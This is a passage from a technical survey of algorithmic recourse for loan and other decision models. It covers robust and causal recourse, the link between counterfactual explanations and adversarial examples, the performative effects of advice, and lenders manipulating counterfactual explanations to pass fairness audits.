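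They also prove that nobody can calculate the best advice for a particular person unless that person's future involves no chance. Advice based on averages for similar people does better. If the distribution of people's features is stable over time, the best advice of this kind stays the best however long a person takes to follow it.

Giving the applicant new advice when she returns does not fully solve the problem, because following that advice also takes time. De Toni and colleagues instead forecast what her data might look like when she finishes. Their algorithm samples possible versions of that data, then uses the nested search of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues to find advice that works for all of them.

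The tests used datasets about loans, income and reoffending, with artificial trends added. On the loan data, advice from six versions of existing robust methods worked for 78% to 92% of people at step 50 of the simulation, but for only 7% to 39% at step 100. Advice from the time-aware method worked for 82% at step 50 and 72% at step 100. It did better at step 100 partly because its advice included raising income, the feature with the trend, while the other methods' advice left income out.

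The results were weaker elsewhere. On the income data, the best existing method did just as well as the time-aware method. On the reoffending data, the time-aware method finished at 78% against 87% for the best alternative, because its forecast underestimated the trend. Even on the loan data, its success rate had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across ten runs, so it probably failed almost completely in some of them. Banks have records of people who applied more than once, but such data are rarely public, and nobody knows how well these forecasts would work on real applicants.

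### Using a forecast of the next model

ROAR assumes that the lender knows only how much its next model might differ from the current one. In practice a lender often knows more, for example that it plans to tighten its policy. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) lets the advice depend on a forecast of the next model, though that forecast may be wrong.

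They define the price of a piece of advice as its loss plus λ times its cost, as in ROAR's objective, and then measure two kinds of regret:

- **Robustness** is the advice's worst price over all permitted models, minus the lowest worst-case price that any advice could achieve.
- **Consistency** is the advice's price under the forecast model, minus the lowest price possible under that model.

The algorithm minimises β × robustness + (1 − β) × consistency, and zero is the best value for both robustness and consistency. Setting β to 0 therefore means trusting the forecast completely, and setting it to 1 means ignoring it.

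Suppose the lender in the loan example expects to replace A with B, and each weight could move by up to 0.2. Advice that works for every permitted model requires about 1.39 units of effort from the applicant. Advice based on the forecast requires only 1, but if the lender keeps A, the applicant scores −0.04 and is refused again.

The algorithm changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that improves the objective most. The worst-case weight for a feature depends only on whether the feature's value is positive or negative, so the algorithm stops when the value reaches zero and updates the worst-case model before continuing. Kayastha and colleagues prove that for logistic regression and similar models this finds the best possible advice when β is 0 or 1. ROAR's gradient steps don't guarantee this. In the experiments, the new algorithm achieved a better combination of robustness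 and consistency than ROAR and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Its advice also often had higher validity on retrained models with smaller feature changes.

Giving up a little robustness often improved consistency a lot. But trusting a bad forecast completely was risky, and results worsened sharply as the forecast's error grew. Kayastha and colleagues take the forecast as given and leave open how a lender would produce one.

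Sometimes the lender has already trained the next model and is waiting to switch, so it doesn't need to forecast. It can look for advice that satisfies both models. In the loan example, such advice takes only 1% more effort than advice that satisfies A alone.

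## How counterfactual explanations relate to adversarial examples

ROAR adapts a defence against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. For instance, an image model may label a photograph of a turtle as a rifle after an attacker makes changes too small for people to notice.

An attacker creates an adversarial example by finding a small change to an input that flips the model's prediction. A lender computing a counterfactual explanation looks for the same kind of change, and Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Adversarial attacks exploit a model's mistakes, so a counterfactual explanation that does the same may give advice that does not help the applicant.

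Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and attribute the difference between them to what the features mean. A lender can describe a change in income in words, but nobody can do that for small changes to thousands of pixels.

### When the two searches find the same point

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of search coincide. They compared the Wachter search with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and C&W (after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner). For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, all three move the input along the weight vector w, so they can differ only in how far they go:

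| Method | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Wachter search | (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) × w |
| DeepFool | −f(x) / ‖w‖² × w |
| C&W | c × w |

Here, s is the target score, and c sets the weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small. In this version of the Wachter search, λ multiplies the squared straight-line distance, so a smaller λ allows a counterfactual further from the original input. As λ approaches zero, the Wachter search gives the same result as DeepFool if the target score is zero, and the same result as C&W if c = (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖².

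In the two-feature loan example, the applicant at (0, 0) has a score of −1 and the weight vector has length 1, so DeepFool moves her to (0.8, 0.6), which is her counterfactual explanation. C&W also moves her there for any c of 1 or more, because going further once the model accepts the input would not improve the attack's objective. The condition on c therefore does not require a different value for each applicant.

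Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the distance between the solutions, but the bounds are very loose. With λ = 0.1, a target score of zero and c = 1, the Wachter search stops 0.09 short of the point that both attacks reach, while both bounds are 9. As λ shrinks, the solutions converge but the bounds grow without limit, because they also cover movement perpendicular to w, which none of the methods produces. The exact formulas are therefore better evidence of similarity than the fact that no bound was violated in the experiments.

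A second pair of methods, C-CHVAE for counterfactuals and NAE for "natural" adversarial examples, searches the compressed representation of a generative model. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and all features are free to change.

The experiments used public data on census income, reoffending and German credit, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how closely a counterfactual method and an attack agreed on the ranking of feature changes. A rank correlation of 1 means the same ranking, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the range of average correlations across the six combinations of data and model.

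| Counterfactual method | C&W | DeepFool | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 0.88–0.98 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.44–0.83 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.52–0.86 | 0.57–0.80 | 0.90–1.00 |

A method's search strategy therefore predicted its results better than its purpose did. C-CHVAE and NAE agreed closely partly because the experimenters gave both the same generative model. The correlations don't reflect the overall size of the changes.

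Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. Their experiments can't settle this question, because they compared the altered cases that the searches produced without checking whether the model was wrong about them.

### Whether the model is wrong about the altered case

That check is central to Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, who argues that sharing a search method does not make the two concepts the same. He defines them as follows:

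- A **counterfactual** is an input that the model classifies differently from the original, at the smallest possible distance.
- An **adversarial** is an input that the model classifies differently from the original, within some chosen distance ε, and that it misclassifies.

To show that a counterfactual need not be an adversarial example, he imagines an image model that is right about every input that has a correct label. For a picture of a 3, a search could still find the most similar picture that the model labels a 9. That picture would be a counterfactual, and it would really show a 9. The model would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could make it give a wrong answer.

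The other difference is that an explanation can mislead if it changes more than necessary, whereas an attack that changes slightly more than necessary still works and may even fool more models. Suppose a woman is refused a loan, and the nearest accepted point differs from her application only in having a higher income. Another close point has a higher income but also changes her gender to male. If the lender showed her the second point, gender would appear to matter even if it had no effect on the decision.

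Freiesleben considers distance the less important difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and it matters even less for recourse. Advice with a safety margin goes past the nearest accepted point, so his strict definition would exclude most robust methods. He accepts that such alternatives can still be useful explanations.

His account also suggests why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images but sensible counterfactuals for loan data. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different things are usually far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to lie where the model has seen no data and makes mistakes. Tables of personal data have fewer features, with simpler links between them, and the search often has extra constraints that keep it near real cases. However,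 researchers have also made adversarial examples for loan data and meaningful counterfactuals for images.

The true label is hard to apply to lending because the altered applicant usually doesn't exist. If the real applicant has neither an income of 0.8 nor savings of 0.6, nobody can observe whether a person with both would have repaid.

### Two extra pets

Freiesleben describes a lender whose model has learned that people with more pets repay more often, perhaps because pets are expensive and their owners tend to be richer. A refused applicant claims two more pets than she has, and the model accepts her. The bank probably can't check, because there is often no official record of who owns a fish or a bird.

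Suppose the loan model adds 0.1 to the score for each pet, and the applicant scores −0.15. Two more pets would raise her score to 0.05, above the threshold. With income alone, she would need an increase of about 0.19.

The edit explains the model accurately. The model would have accepted her with two more pets, and she learns that pets count. But it is bad advice, because she would have to either lie to the bank or buy the pets, which would add to her expenses without making her more likely to repay. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, point out that such advice puts both lender and borrower at long-term financial risk.

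The same edit is useful to an auditor, however, because it shows that the model relies on a number that applicants can easily misstate and that has little to do with their ability to repay. The auditor needs some knowledge of lending to recognise this as a fault, because a search would present a change in savings in the same way. The number of pets might even make the model's predictions more accurate if applicants reported it honestly.

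The lender could improve its advice by preventing the search from changing the number of pets. But the model would still use that number, and an auditor who saw only the improved advice would miss the problem.

The case also exposes a weakness in using the true label to identify adversarial examples. Two refused applicants could have identical data even though one would default and the other would repay. If both claim two more pets and the model accepts both, the edit and the flaw in the model are the same in each case. But only the first applicant's edited application counts as an adversarial example, because the model is wrong to accept her and right to accept the other.

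Freiesleben suggests a better approach for future work, which is to treat adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly alter the prediction. By that standard, both applicants have exploited the same fault. The difficulty is knowing which features are causally irrelevant, though he thinks partial knowledge may often be enough.

### Accepted points unconnected to any real case

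Some questionable counterfactuals come from regions where the model behaves oddly rather than from an irrelevant feature. For example, a model can accept people in a small region where the training data contain no successful applicants. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path links it to a correctly classified training case with the same prediction, without crossing the decision boundary. They give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation not based on any existing medical case would be useless or even dangerous.

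They designed a test for how common unjustified counterfactuals are near a given person:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly places in the other class, and draw a sphere around the person that reaches it.
2. Sample many random points inside the sphere and keep those that the model also places in the other class.
3. Group points that are close enough together to form a chain. Any group linked to the training case is justified.
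4. Search outwards for chains linking the remaining groups to other correctly classified training cases. Groups that never connect are unjustified.

In one demonstration, a random forest with three trees was 98% accurate on new cases from a simple artificial dataset, but the test still found an unjustified pocket close to one of the cases. Laugel and colleagues found a high risk of such pockets on several other datasets, and most of the counterfactual methods they examined did not distinguish justified points from unjustified ones.

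The test needs the training data, which applicants and outside auditors rarely have. It can also miss small pockets if it samples too few points, or join separate regions if it allows long gaps in a chain. Laugel and colleagues intended it for data with few features.

A counterfactual can pass the test and still be bad advice. In a linear model, all accepted points form one connected region, so every counterfactual is justified if the training data contain at least one correctly accepted applicant. The counterfactual that adds two pets would therefore pass. Justification is also weaker than data support, because the path to a real case can be very long. In the loan model with pets, an applicant with no income and hundreds of pets would pass.

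### Training models to resist small changes

If some counterfactuals exploit a model's mistakes, a developer might try to remove those mistakes with adversarial training. The usual method chooses the model's weights to minimise

average over training cases of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

where y is the correct label, δ is a change to the input, and ε is the largest change that the model should resist. If training succeeds completely, an applicant in the training data whom the model rightly refuses will still be refused after any change of size up to ε. Her recourse must therefore cost more than ε.

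Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured the effect on recourse. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on German credit, census income and bail data, with ε from 0 to 0.3. They then searched for recourse with the Wachter search, C-CHVAE, ROAR and Growing Spheres, which samples random points in spheres of changing size around the person.

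The cost of recourse rose with ε on all three datasets. Validity fell, reaching zero on average for ε above 0.2. On the census data, making the neural network deeper or wider did not change either effect much.

Krishna and colleagues measured validity as the share of people for whom a search with limited computing resources produced an accepted point, so a validity of zero does not mean that these applicants had no recourse. The evidence that adversarial training increases the cost of recourse is experimental. Their theorem on cost for linear models does not prove this increase, because it limits how much more recourse can cost under the ordinary model than under the robust one, whereas their experiments found higher costs under the robust model.

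Some of that increase may be desirable. Adversarial training can remove easy changes that only fool the model, such as declaring two more pets. But the formula does not distinguish a false statement about pets from a real rise in savings, so the model learns to resist both. Krishna and colleagues measured cost and validity, which cannot show how much of the lost recourse would have helped applicants.

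Hardy and colleagues tried *adaptive* adversarial training, which gives each training case its own ε. In one version, the algorithm raises a case's ε when an attack of the current size fails and lowers it when the attack succeeds. Cases close to the other class end up with a small ε, so people near the decision boundary can still have recourse that requires only small changes.

Hardy and colleagues tested recourse from the Wachter search, C-CHVAE and Growing Spheres, and found that adaptive training made models more robust with little effect on recourse cost. This is compatible with the results of Krishna and colleagues, who used the same ε for every case. But the people who keep low-cost recourse are also those for whom small changes can still alter the model's decision. For example, an applicant just below the threshold might still be accepted by falsely claiming to own a pet.

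Robust training has a clearer benefit for images. Jeanneret (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, notes that attacks on robust image models change the picture in meaningful ways, which makes them useful as counterfactual explanations. The same attacks are impractical as explanations for ordinary models. An auditor can't solve this by explaining a robust replacement, because the auditor needs to find the faults of the model in use.

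## Advice that changes the decision but not the person's prospects

Take the applicant at (0, 0) who cannot change her income. The lender tells her, correctly, that it would have accepted her if her savings had been 1.67 higher. She borrows the money from her brother, pays it into her account and reapplies. The model accepts her because her score depends on her balance, not on where the money came from. She is no more likely to repay than before, and probably less, since she now has two debts. If she had built up the same balance by spending less, she might have become a better borrower, but the explanation doesn't distinguish between these two ways of raising her savings.

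Recourse is *misleading* when it describes the model correctly but does not give the person what it seems to offer. She may be unable to follow the advice, or its side effects may stop it from working. It may also get her accepted without *improvement*, meaning a change in the real outcome that the model predicts, such as whether she repays a loan. Counterfactual explanations do not guarantee improvement. Wachter and colleagues compare them to statements about what somebody believes, and point out that beliefs need not reflect reality.

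### Reasons that offer no way forward

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants a list of principal reasons. Companies typically choose these reasons with attribution methods such as LIME or SHAP, which score each feature by how much it contributed to the prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows that this can produce "reasons without recourse", because a feature can contribute a lot to a refusal and still give the applicant no way to reverse it.

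For one person in the Give Me Some Credit data, changing the four features with the highest SHAP scores could not have led to approval. These included age, which nobody can change, and credit utilisation, which this person could have changed but still not been approved. Changes to two other features, including monthly income, could have led to approval.

Sometimes nothing an applicant can do will get her approved. In an example by Cheon and colleagues, a model uses only two facts, whether a person is at least 60 and whether she has at least $60,000 in savings. Of the people with that much saved, 30 of the 40 younger ones repaid, but only 10 of the 40 older ones did. The most accurate model therefore refuses everyone aged 60 or over. If the lender names savings as a reason, an older applicant could save $60,000 and still be refused.

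Cheon and colleagues propose choosing features by a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to one feature that would get the person accepted. Their example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept her with two loans or none but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her accepted, so it scores 1, while age scores 0.

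The score depends heavily on which changes count as possible. In the two-feature loan example, only a rise in savings of at least 1.67 would work. Savings would score 17% if they could rise by anything up to 2, and 67% if they could rise by up to 5, even with the same applicant and model. Cheon and colleagues describe the scores as upper bounds when the only restrictions are physical limits and the way the data are encoded.

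One proposal is that when no change by the applicant can help, the lender could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. Notifying regulators is sensible, but an applicant refused because of her age has a strong claim to know that. Barocas and colleagues quote the American rule that a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for its decision. They also warn that explanations limited to what people can change may lead them to believe that they controlled the outcome.

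### Why a nearby accepted point is not an action

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few features:

1. A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world.
2. The spread of the training data shows how changes in different features compare.
3. The lender can ignore the rest of the person's life.
4. The model stays the same, responds in one direction as a feature rises, and has only two possible outcomes.

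Their main example is a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant told to earn more could take a better-paid job, but that would reset his length of employment, and the lender might refuse him again. If he waited for a raise instead, his length of employment would also grow, so he would need a smaller raise than the explanation stated.

The other assumptions also fail in ordinary situations. One lender's data may equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, but neither figure reflects how hard those changes would be for a particular applicant. Staying in a job may improve someone's chance of getting a loan, but it is bad advice if they need the health insurance a new job offers. An explanation of how to get a high-interest loan is of little use to a borrower who would accept only a low rate.

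Earlier methods treated the differences between a person's data and a nearby accepted point as a set of actions. Karimi and colleagues prove that making those changes is guaranteed to take the person to the intended point only if the changed features do not affect any others. In one of their examples, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there. Moving uphill also lowers the temperature, by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the predicted yield may not rise.

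The same thing can happen in the loan example. Raising income by 1.25 is enough if savings stay the same. But if the better job is in another city and moving lowers the applicant's savings by 0.3, her score is 1 − 0.18 − 1 = −0.18 and the lender refuses her. Side effects can also help, for example when part of a raise goes into savings, so advice can still work when following it doesn't lead to the intended point.

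Causal recourse accounts for such side effects, but its only goal is still to change the model's decision. A causal model that covers the applicant's income and savings but not repayment cannot distinguish borrowing the 1.67 from saving it.

### Recommending only changes that improve the outcome

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) simulates a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts that they do not have Covid. Vaccination affects infection, and infection affects symptoms. The model admits anyone without symptoms, so causal recourse advises people to suppress theirs, for example with cough drops. In the simulation, suppressing symptoms takes a fifth of the effort of getting vaccinated, but it does not cure the infection. Among people who follow the advice, the model's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 5%.

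König and colleagues therefore replace the requirement that the model accept the person with a requirement that the real outcome improve. Their method looks for the action a that minimises

cost(a, x), subject to P(good outcome after a, given x) ≥ γ

where x is the person's current data and γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The method never recommends changing a feature that does not affect the outcome, since that would take effort and add nothing to the probability.

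One version calculates the probability for the individual, and needs a full causal model with an equation for every feature and for the outcome. It has three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factors that could have produced the person's data. Nobody knows yet whether she would have repaid, so the method considers both possibilities and weights them by their predicted probability.
2. Set the features that the action changes to their new values.
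3. Recalculate everything that depends on them, including the outcome, with the unobserved factors unchanged.

Repeating this many times gives the share of cases that end well. Another version needs only a map of which variables affect which and the assumption that no hidden factor influences two of them. It estimates the average result for people who share all the features that the action does not affect.

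Improvement helps the applicant little if the lender still refuses her. König and colleagues prove that the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the predicted probability at which the model accepts. With t = 0.5, a γ of 95% guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, but a γ of 75% guarantees only a 50% chance. The proof requires the model's average score after the action to equal the real probability of a good outcome. An optimal ordinary model meets this condition for the group version, but the individual version needs a special model that also uses the applicant's earlier data.

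They tested the methods on four simulated problems, including one in which an employer predicts programmers' skill from their education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each cell below gives the percentage of people who improved, the percentage accepted by other models trained on the same data, and the average cost. Both causal methods are the individual versions with a target of 90%. For causal recourse, this target is the probability of acceptance.

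| Problem | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41%, 60%, 3.08 | 47%, 72%, 2.36 | 90%, 98%, 3.70 |
| Three features, one an effect | 17%, 67%, 2.28 | 24%, 71%, 2.24 | 91%, 100%, 3.00 |
| Programming skill | 0%, 76%, 1.34 | 0%, 70%, 0.10 | 96%, 96%, 10.38 |
| Covid screening | 0%, 100%, 0.60 | 0%, 100%, 0.55 | 89%, 89%, 1.61 |

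The improvement-focused advice led to large gains in real outcomes in every test, but the evidence on acceptance is more mixed. König and colleagues write that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice from the two older methods, but in these tests the other models accepted most of them. On the Covid problem, they accepted everyone who had suppressed their symptoms but only 89% of those who had followed the improvement-focused advice.

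The differences in cost reflect weights the researchers chose. For programmers, improvement-focused advice cost about 100 times as much as causal recourse because the cost formula assigns 5 to each step in education or experience and 0.0001 to each extra GitHub contribution.

The method also had the correct causal model in every test, which no lender has. For instance, savings may help people repay by carrying them through a bad month, or may only indicate careful habits that would have led them to repay anyway. Saving more would improve the applicant's prospects in the first case but perhaps not in the second, and a lender's records may be consistent with both explanations. König and colleagues acknowledge that causal maps are rarely available and that the assumption of no hidden common causes is hard to test, but they argue that nobody can guide action without causal knowledge.

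### Whether people are entitled to the easier route

An applicant might object that she asked how to get the loan, not how to become a better borrower. If the lender accepts anyone with a large enough balance, she seems entitled to know the rule it applies to her. Barocas and colleagues give this objection some support. They argue that counterfactual explanations respect people's autonomy by showing them how their choices affect outcomes, and that a lender who decides what is best for them practises "paternalism in the name of autonomy".

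König and colleagues argue that advice is bad for both sides if it changes the decision without improving the applicant's prospects. A lender that promises to honour such advice commits itself to wrong decisions, but without that promise the applicant may put effort into changes that don't affect the next model's decision. The researchers accept that gaming a model may be justified when the model performs a morally questionable task.

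Although this is a good reason not to recommend borrowing the savings, it hardly justifies concealing that the model would accept them. König and colleagues themselves distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. If a model keeps someone out of an event because of a spurious link between her country of origin and Covid, they want her to know that a different country would have lowered her predicted risk. A lender could likewise tell an applicant what would have changed its decision and, separately, what would probably help her repay.

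To give advice of the second kind, the lender must judge what is good for her, and its interests may differ from hers. Tailoring the advice could also require details of her health, family and plans that she would rather keep private. Barocas and colleagues therefore suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the person's best interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

### When many people follow the same advice

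One applicant with borrowed savings has almost no effect on a lender's data, but if thousands borrowed theirs, savings would predict repayment less well and retraining the loan model would reduce their weight. Suppose the weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and nothing else changes. An applicant at (0.8, 0.6) who saved the money herself and never asked for advice would now score 0.64 + 0.18 − 1 = −0.18, and the lender would refuse her because other applicants had borrowed their savings.

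König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study advice that defeats itself in this way. Here the model changes because of the advice, unlike in ordinary retraining on new data. They call recourse *performatively valid* if an optimal retrained model still accepts every kind of applicant that the old one accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

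It has been proved that, if there are no hidden common causes, recourse can stop working after a model is retrained only because of features that are effects of the outcome. GitHub activity is an effect of programming skill, and software can generate it automatically. Once enough applicants use such software, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may ignore it. A master's degree, by contrast, teaches people something, so later models will probably continue to reward it.

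Even advice to change a cause of being qualified can fail if the model used an effect of being qualified to decide whom to refuse. In one example, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. Applicants without a degree are active on GitHub if and only if they are qualified, while everyone with a degree is active. The model accepts anyone who is active, so the people it refuses have no degree and are all unqualified. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, because they also tend to lack autonomy, which the model cannot observe.

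When these people make up 20% of the new training data, only 43% of degree holders are qualified, and the retrained model refuses all degree holders. By the same arithmetic, a share of about 7% would be enough to cause this. The degree helped some people, but the combined effect of their following the advice harmed everyone who already had one. With a target of 90%, the individual version of improvement-focused recourse would not have recommended the degree, because it would have predicted the 18%.

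König and colleagues prove that changing only causes is safe if the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, like the weather on a different day. They also prove it is safe if those influences stay the same and enter the causal equations in certain simple ways, such as by addition.

In experiments on five kinds of simulated data and one model of college grades, researchers retrained the decision model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed advice. For counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, the acceptance rate on the college data dropped by nearly 80%. For improvement-focused recourse, it did not change in any setting. The researchers had set the effort required for each change so that changing an effect was always more attractive than changing a cause, so the results show how badly such advice can fail but not how often lenders would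 give it.

#### A boundary that moves the other way

*Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier simulation in which the model became more lenient. In each of 50 rounds, 5% of the people in the refused class followed the advice exactly, and the researchers then trained the model further on the altered data. They used four artificial datasets and three real ones, two about credit and one about house prices.

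The models generally became worse at predicting cases kept out of the simulation. On credit card default data, the F-score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.1 on average for the worst-affected method. On one artificial dataset, the final model classified up to nearly 25% of people differently from the original.

The models became more lenient because the simulation labelled everyone who had followed the advice as a good case. Training then moved the decision boundary towards the refused group, so later applicants needed smaller changes. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling rule may be too simple. In the work of König and colleagues, the model is retrained on applicants' actual outcomes, so it can become stricter. A real lender's model might become more lenient first and stricter later, since it can take years to learn who defaults.

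They describe the damage as an external cost, which one person's choice imposes on others. For example, a university whose new students fail more often might stop offering recourse to future applicants. They propose adding a term for this cost to the search objective. One version penalises advice on which the current model has a high loss, and another favours advice closer to the average accepted case. Both reduced the changes to the model on most of the artificial data, as did requiring a higher score, but the benefits on real data were smaller. With all three methods the applicant has to do more, and none checks whether her prospects have improved.

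### How recourse can make decisions less accurate

Recourse can increase a lender's errors even if the model never changes and everyone who follows the advice becomes a better borrower. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove this for an optimal model that accepts people who are at least 50% likely to repay.

Suppose 100 refused applicants follow the advice, and 10 of them would have repaid a loan without changing anything. Without recourse, the lender wrongly refuses those 10. The advice takes all 100 to the decision boundary, where the probability of repayment is one half, and the lender now approves them. If their prospects change to match their new data, 50 default, and the lender is wrong about those 50. If their prospects stay the same, only the original 10 repay, and the lender is wrong about the other 90. In a simulated example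 with two overlapping groups, the overall error rate rises from about 12% to 31% when prospects change and to 50% when they do not.

When prospects improve, Fokkema and colleagues are too quick to call recourse harmful because it increases errors in this way. Forty more people can now repay. If a repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs it, the lender breaks even on these 100 people, as it did when it lent to none of them. The harm falls on the 50 who default and has to be weighed against the benefit to the 50 who repay. When prospects do not improve, the lender loses money and 90 people default.

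More demanding advice can avoid the problem. If each of the 100 people reached a 95% chance of repaying, the lender would be wrong about only five of them, fewer than before. Advice that raised the chance to only 80% would still increase the lender's errors, to 20.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its threshold in advance. In the loan example, if everyone who needs to move no more than 0.5 does so, the lender could raise the required total from 1 to 1.5 and the same people would end up with loans. But the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), whom it used to accept without any changes, would first have to reach (1.2, 0.9). Recourse only creates work for applicants if such changes do not affect repayment, but if the changes improve repayment, the same borrowers default less often.

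Fokkema and colleagues tested ten classifiers on artificial and real data, assuming throughout that people's prospects improve to match their new features. Errors rose in most cases. On census data with the Wachter search, the error rate of logistic regression rose from 21% to 30%, while that of a boosted-tree model fell from 15% to 5%. Results on the Give Me Some Credit data were too noisy to support a conclusion. Because the real datasets do not record what happened to anyone who followed advice, the researchers estimated the probabilities of the new outcomes using another model trained on the original records.

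They conclude from these results that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. The results support this conclusion well for advice that stops at the decision boundary, which most standard methods produce.

### Evidence from real applicants

These experiments used simulated applicants, not real people. The simulated applicants follow the advice exactly, and the researchers decide in advance whether doing so makes them better borrowers. A real person told to raise her savings might spend less, borrow from her brother or give up. Which of the results above applies to her depends on what she does, which these experiments did not measure.

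Barocas and colleagues called for research on what people do with such explanations. They suggested using records of how earlier applicants went from refusal to approval, and talking to people about their everyday strategies, as Malte Ziewitz and Ranjit Singh had been doing with people trying to restore their credit. Records of second applications alone would not reveal misleading recourse, because the applicant with her brother's money would count as a success. A study would also have to find out how people made the changes and whether they later repaid, and compare them with similar people who had received no advice.

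## Models built so that their explanations look fair

Some explanations mislead because the model's owner wants them to. Auditors use counterfactual explanations to check whether a model treats groups such as men and women the same way, so a lender that favours one group has a reason to make its explanations look fair.

The audit compares how much effort the model demands of each group. A model has *recourse fairness* if

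|average cost for refused members of group 1 − average cost for refused members of group 2| ≤ τ

where τ is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. The auditor takes the people whom the model refused, computes a counterfactual explanation for each of them with a standard method, and compares the two averages. In the two-feature loan example, a person's cost of recourse equals the amount by which her score falls short of zero. If refused women score −0.7 on average and refused men −0.5, the gap is 0.2. The model passes if τ is 0.25 and fails if τ is 0.1.

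Checks on a model's decisions can miss such a gap in recourse. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* examined credit and income models before and after standard corrections for biased decisions. Giving some training records more weight than others widened the gap in recourse. Resampling the records near the decision boundary tended to make both decisions and recourse fairer.

The measure is itself flawed because it averages only over refused people. Suppose the loan model refuses ten women, each at a distance of 1 from acceptance. The lender then raises the threshold for women by 0.1. Those ten are now 1.1 away, and the model also refuses 20 women who used to pass narrowly and are now 0.05 away on average. The average distance for refused women drops from 1 to 0.4, although all 30 are worse off. An auditor who looked only at this average would conclude that the model now treated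 women better.

### One audit result, two kinds of advice

In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built models specifically to pass the audit. Recourse from these models looks about equally hard for two groups, but it becomes much easier for one group once that group's data are slightly shifted. In their illustration, a lender refuses a man and a woman, and a standard method gives them similar advice. When the lender changes the man's age by half a year before running the same method, he gets advice that is far easier to follow.

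A gradient search for counterfactuals can end in very different places from almost identical starting points, which makes some explanations unstable even when no one has manipulated the model. Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can create this instability deliberately and choose which group benefits.

The earlier one-feature example, with accepted points at 1 and −3, shows how the deception works. An auditor who runs the search for a man and a woman at −0.01 gets a change of 2.99 for both and finds no gap. When the man asks for advice, the lender first adds 0.02 to his data. The search then starts at 0.01, goes right and ends at 1, which is 1.01 from his true value. The lender still tells the woman to change by 2.99, even though she would also be accepted at 1.

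The man's advice and the advice in the audit are both valid. The size of the man's change includes the shift, because Slack and colleagues measured it from his real data. The auditor's mistake is to believe that the search has found roughly the easiest change.

### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues tested four methods that search in this way: the Wachter search, a variant of it that also penalises squared distance, prototype-guided search, and DiCE. For DiCE, they generated four counterfactuals and kept the closest. They used two datasets and built a separate neural network, with four layers of 200 units, to deceive each method on each dataset.

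The Communities and Crime dataset describes US communities, and the model predicts whether they have violent crime. The protected group was mostly black communities, and the favourable outcome was a prediction of low risk. The search could change all 99 features, including demographic ones, so the distances it measures do not represent efforts a town could plausibly make. In the German credit data, the protected group was women, and the search could change seven numerical features.

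The table gives average costs from the final version of Slack and colleagues' paper, and the last column is recalculated from those averages. The methods define distance differently, so costs are safer to compare within a row than between rows.

| Data and method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the shift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Wachter search | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
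| Crime, sparse variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Crime, prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.7 times |
| Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |
| Credit, Wachter search | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.6 times |
| Credit, sparse variant | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.1 times |
| Credit, prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 3.0 times |
| Credit, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0 times |

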